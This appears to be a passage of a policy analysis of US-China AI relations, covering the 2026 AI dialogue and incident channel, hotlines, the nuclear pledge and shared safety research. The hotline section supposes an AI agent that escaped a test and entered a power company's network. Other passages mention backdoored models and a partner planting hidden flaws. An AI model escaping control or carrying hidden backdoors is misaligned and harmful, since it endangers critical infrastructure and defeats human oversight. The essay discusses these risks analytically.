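- **Backdoors:** A ban would remove the risk wherever companies obeyed it. This is the strongest reason to keep Chinese models out of power grids and military systems, where a single failure could do great harm.

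Wang's team calls such testing a typical tactic for frightening companies. But a tester with a political motive can still be right, and Chinese developers can repeat CAISI's experiments because the models' weights are public. If the US government made the models harder to obtain, fewer independent researchers could check either side's claims.

### Research with military-linked institutes

In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the Select Committee examined research that the Pentagon helped fund. It identified about 1,400 papers written with Chinese partners over two years, more than half of which involved institutions connected to China's defence research and industry. One paper on decision-making under uncertainty had co-authors at Beihang University, which trains many of China's weapons engineers. The committee thought the work could help with electronic warfare and cyber defence.

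The papers show that American defence money supported work with these institutions, but not that the Chinese military gained anything it could not have learned from the published results. The committee's concern is still reasonable, because collaborators also share unpublished knowledge, such as which approaches failed.

Ending Pentagon funding for work with such institutions would remove the subsidy and most of that informal teaching. Chinese military researchers could still use American work without an American co-author, as those who adapted Meta's Llama did using the model's weights. A rule limited to named defence institutions would therefore achieve most of what the committee wants. Extending it to all Chinese universities would mainly affect people with no military connection.

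### Can spies replace open contact?

When critics worry that broad separation would make it harder to see what China is doing, its supporters reply that the United States has satellites, hackers and informants, and that China's government chooses what its companies may publish. Dean Cheng made a similar point about China's space programme.

The argument is strongest for military AI, where public research reveals little. It is weaker for commercial models, because testers who have the weights can check a company's claims, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

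Iraq shows the risk of relying on secret sources alone. United Nations weapons inspectors left the country in December 1998. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that the agencies had depended heavily on the inspectors and had no source of their own inside Iraq's weapons programmes once the inspectors left.

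The Iraq case shows that an intelligence service doesn't automatically find new sources when open access ends. Better information might not have prevented the war, since the United States invaded even after inspectors returned in November 2002 and found little.

Secret findings are also harder to use and correct. An American bank that wants to know whether a Chinese model is safe can read CAISI's report but not a classified one. Foreign scientists can point out errors in a published test, but a mistaken classified estimate may be read by only a few people, some of whom want it to be true. Open contact also makes espionage more productive, because an analyst who has read a lab's papers can better judge whether a stolen document is genuine.

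Intelligence agencies can replace some of the information that cutting ties would remove, mainly about plans and unreleased systems. They would have trouble replacing the thousands of outside engineers who now test Chinese models for their own reasons.

### The September 2026 agreement

The American and Chinese governments have kept talking about AI while adding restrictions. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, officials discussed a regular dialogue on AI risk but produced no schedule, working group or signed text, The Next Web reported. Fudan University (2026) still called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

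In September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) both called this the countries' first AI dialogue. It was the first within the trade talks, but the two governments had already held one in Geneva in May 2024.

Trump and Xi then met at the White House on 24 September. Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

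Each government instead published its own account of what the two had agreed. The quotations below come from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
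| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the American and Chinese texts probably mean the same thing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference could matter in an emergency, because an American official might take an "SI incident" to mean something dramatic, while a Chinese official might expect to hear about any serious fault.

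Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the negotiators had run short of time and left the details for November. It wanted them to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

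The governments also disagreed about how far the talks should go. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed more dialogue with Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. By early October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

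### Did the November meeting take place?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it. Washington had tightened its limits on AI chips just before the meeting.

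The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on.

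It is less clear whether the AI dialogue itself met. Bessent expected the summit to advance the dialogue and lead to the sharing of testing methods, according to a pre-summit account in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. On 24 November, a Caixin opinion article by Gilad Abiri still described the next session as planned for that month. Officials may have counted their talks in Shenzhen as the session or missed the date.

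The incident channel also lacks public rules. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments hadn't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

### What a hotline can tell a rival

A hotline works best when both sides can see an event but may interpret it differently. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, the US Navy sent aircraft to help the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were coming, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on someone else.

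An AI incident could need a similar explanation. Suppose Chinese engineers find an AI agent inside a power company's network and trace it to American servers. They think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington then reports that a model has escaped from a test. If the United States would send that message after 90% of accidents, but would also send it as cover for 60% of attacks, the chance that this is an accident becomes:

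(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

The message has barely helped. If an alert had to include enough technical detail for the Chinese engineers to find and stop the agent, an attacker would rarely reveal that much, perhaps one time in ten, and the same calculation would give 90%. The rules on what an alert must contain, which the governments have not yet published, therefore matter more than the speed of the connection.

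Officials also have to answer when the other side calls. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. The September summit produced a separate plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such working-level contacts might do more to make the relationship last than the leaders' personal friendliness does.

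A government uses a hotline when it wants to tell a rival that something has gone wrong. It has no reason to announce a successful new model that way, so a hotline doesn't show either side what the other is building. Officials could learn more from regular talks, especially if they compared test results, but sharing testing methods would show only how each side looks for danger, not what it has found. Abiri thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each side could then at least learn which precautions to expect from the other's labs.

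### The nuclear pledge and the science agreement

Two agreements from the last months of the Biden administration are narrower. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's summary also includes a general commitment to prudence in military AI, but not the agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems that some accounts report.

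The pledge required neither side to give up anything it wanted to keep, which is probably why they could agree on it. They did not arrange any inspections. AI could also influence a launch without breaking the pledge. For instance, it could analyse radar data and wrongly warn of incoming missiles, and a president who believed the warning would still be the one deciding whether to launch.

On 13 December 2024 the American and Chinese governments renewed their science and technology agreement, which dates from 1979. Scientists working under it have studied earthquakes, influenza and crops. One joint study, of about 250,000 Chinese women, showed that folic acid prevents many cases of spina bifida, a serious birth defect.

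The renewal runs for five years from August 2024, when the previous term expired. The State Department limited it to basic research, excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI, and added rules on researcher safety and data sharing. The agreement covers only work between government agencies, so it neither protects nor restricts joint papers by university or company researchers. It keeps officials and scientists in touch, but the US government will learn almost nothing about Chinese AI from it.

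### Which safety research could rivals share?

American AI safety researchers have worked with co-authors in China more often than in any other foreign country since 2017, though most of their papers have no foreign author. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether governments could safely expand such work. It considers four dangers: joint research might make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw.

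| Area | Example | Main danger | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors see sensitive equipment; a partner builds in a way to cheat | Easier |
| Protocols | A shared definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the rules to suit itself | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or research software | A partner uses them to build something harmful | Harder |
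| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon | Testers reveal knowledge of weapons or weak points | Harder |

There are Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because it was safer if Soviet weapons had them too. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. American and Soviet scientists later tested ways of verifying nuclear agreements together.

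Bucknall and colleagues think working together on protocols is relatively safe because the participants mostly write down what they already know. One of their examples is a shared definition of an AI incident, which the new channel lacks. They also suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws, so that neither government could easily hide a way to cheat.

These are expert judgments rather than measurements, and the study did not compare how useful the four areas would be. The safer areas may be less useful. A protocol exposes few secrets, so each government learns little from it about the other's AI. They would learn much more from joint evaluations, which would show what a model could do, but that is the information each most wants to protect.

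Verification could get round this problem, because it is meant to confirm one claim without revealing everything else. A country might prove that a data centre had stayed below an agreed limit on computing power while keeping its models and methods secret. The tools are still at an early stage, and they would have to withstand tampering by the chips' owner.
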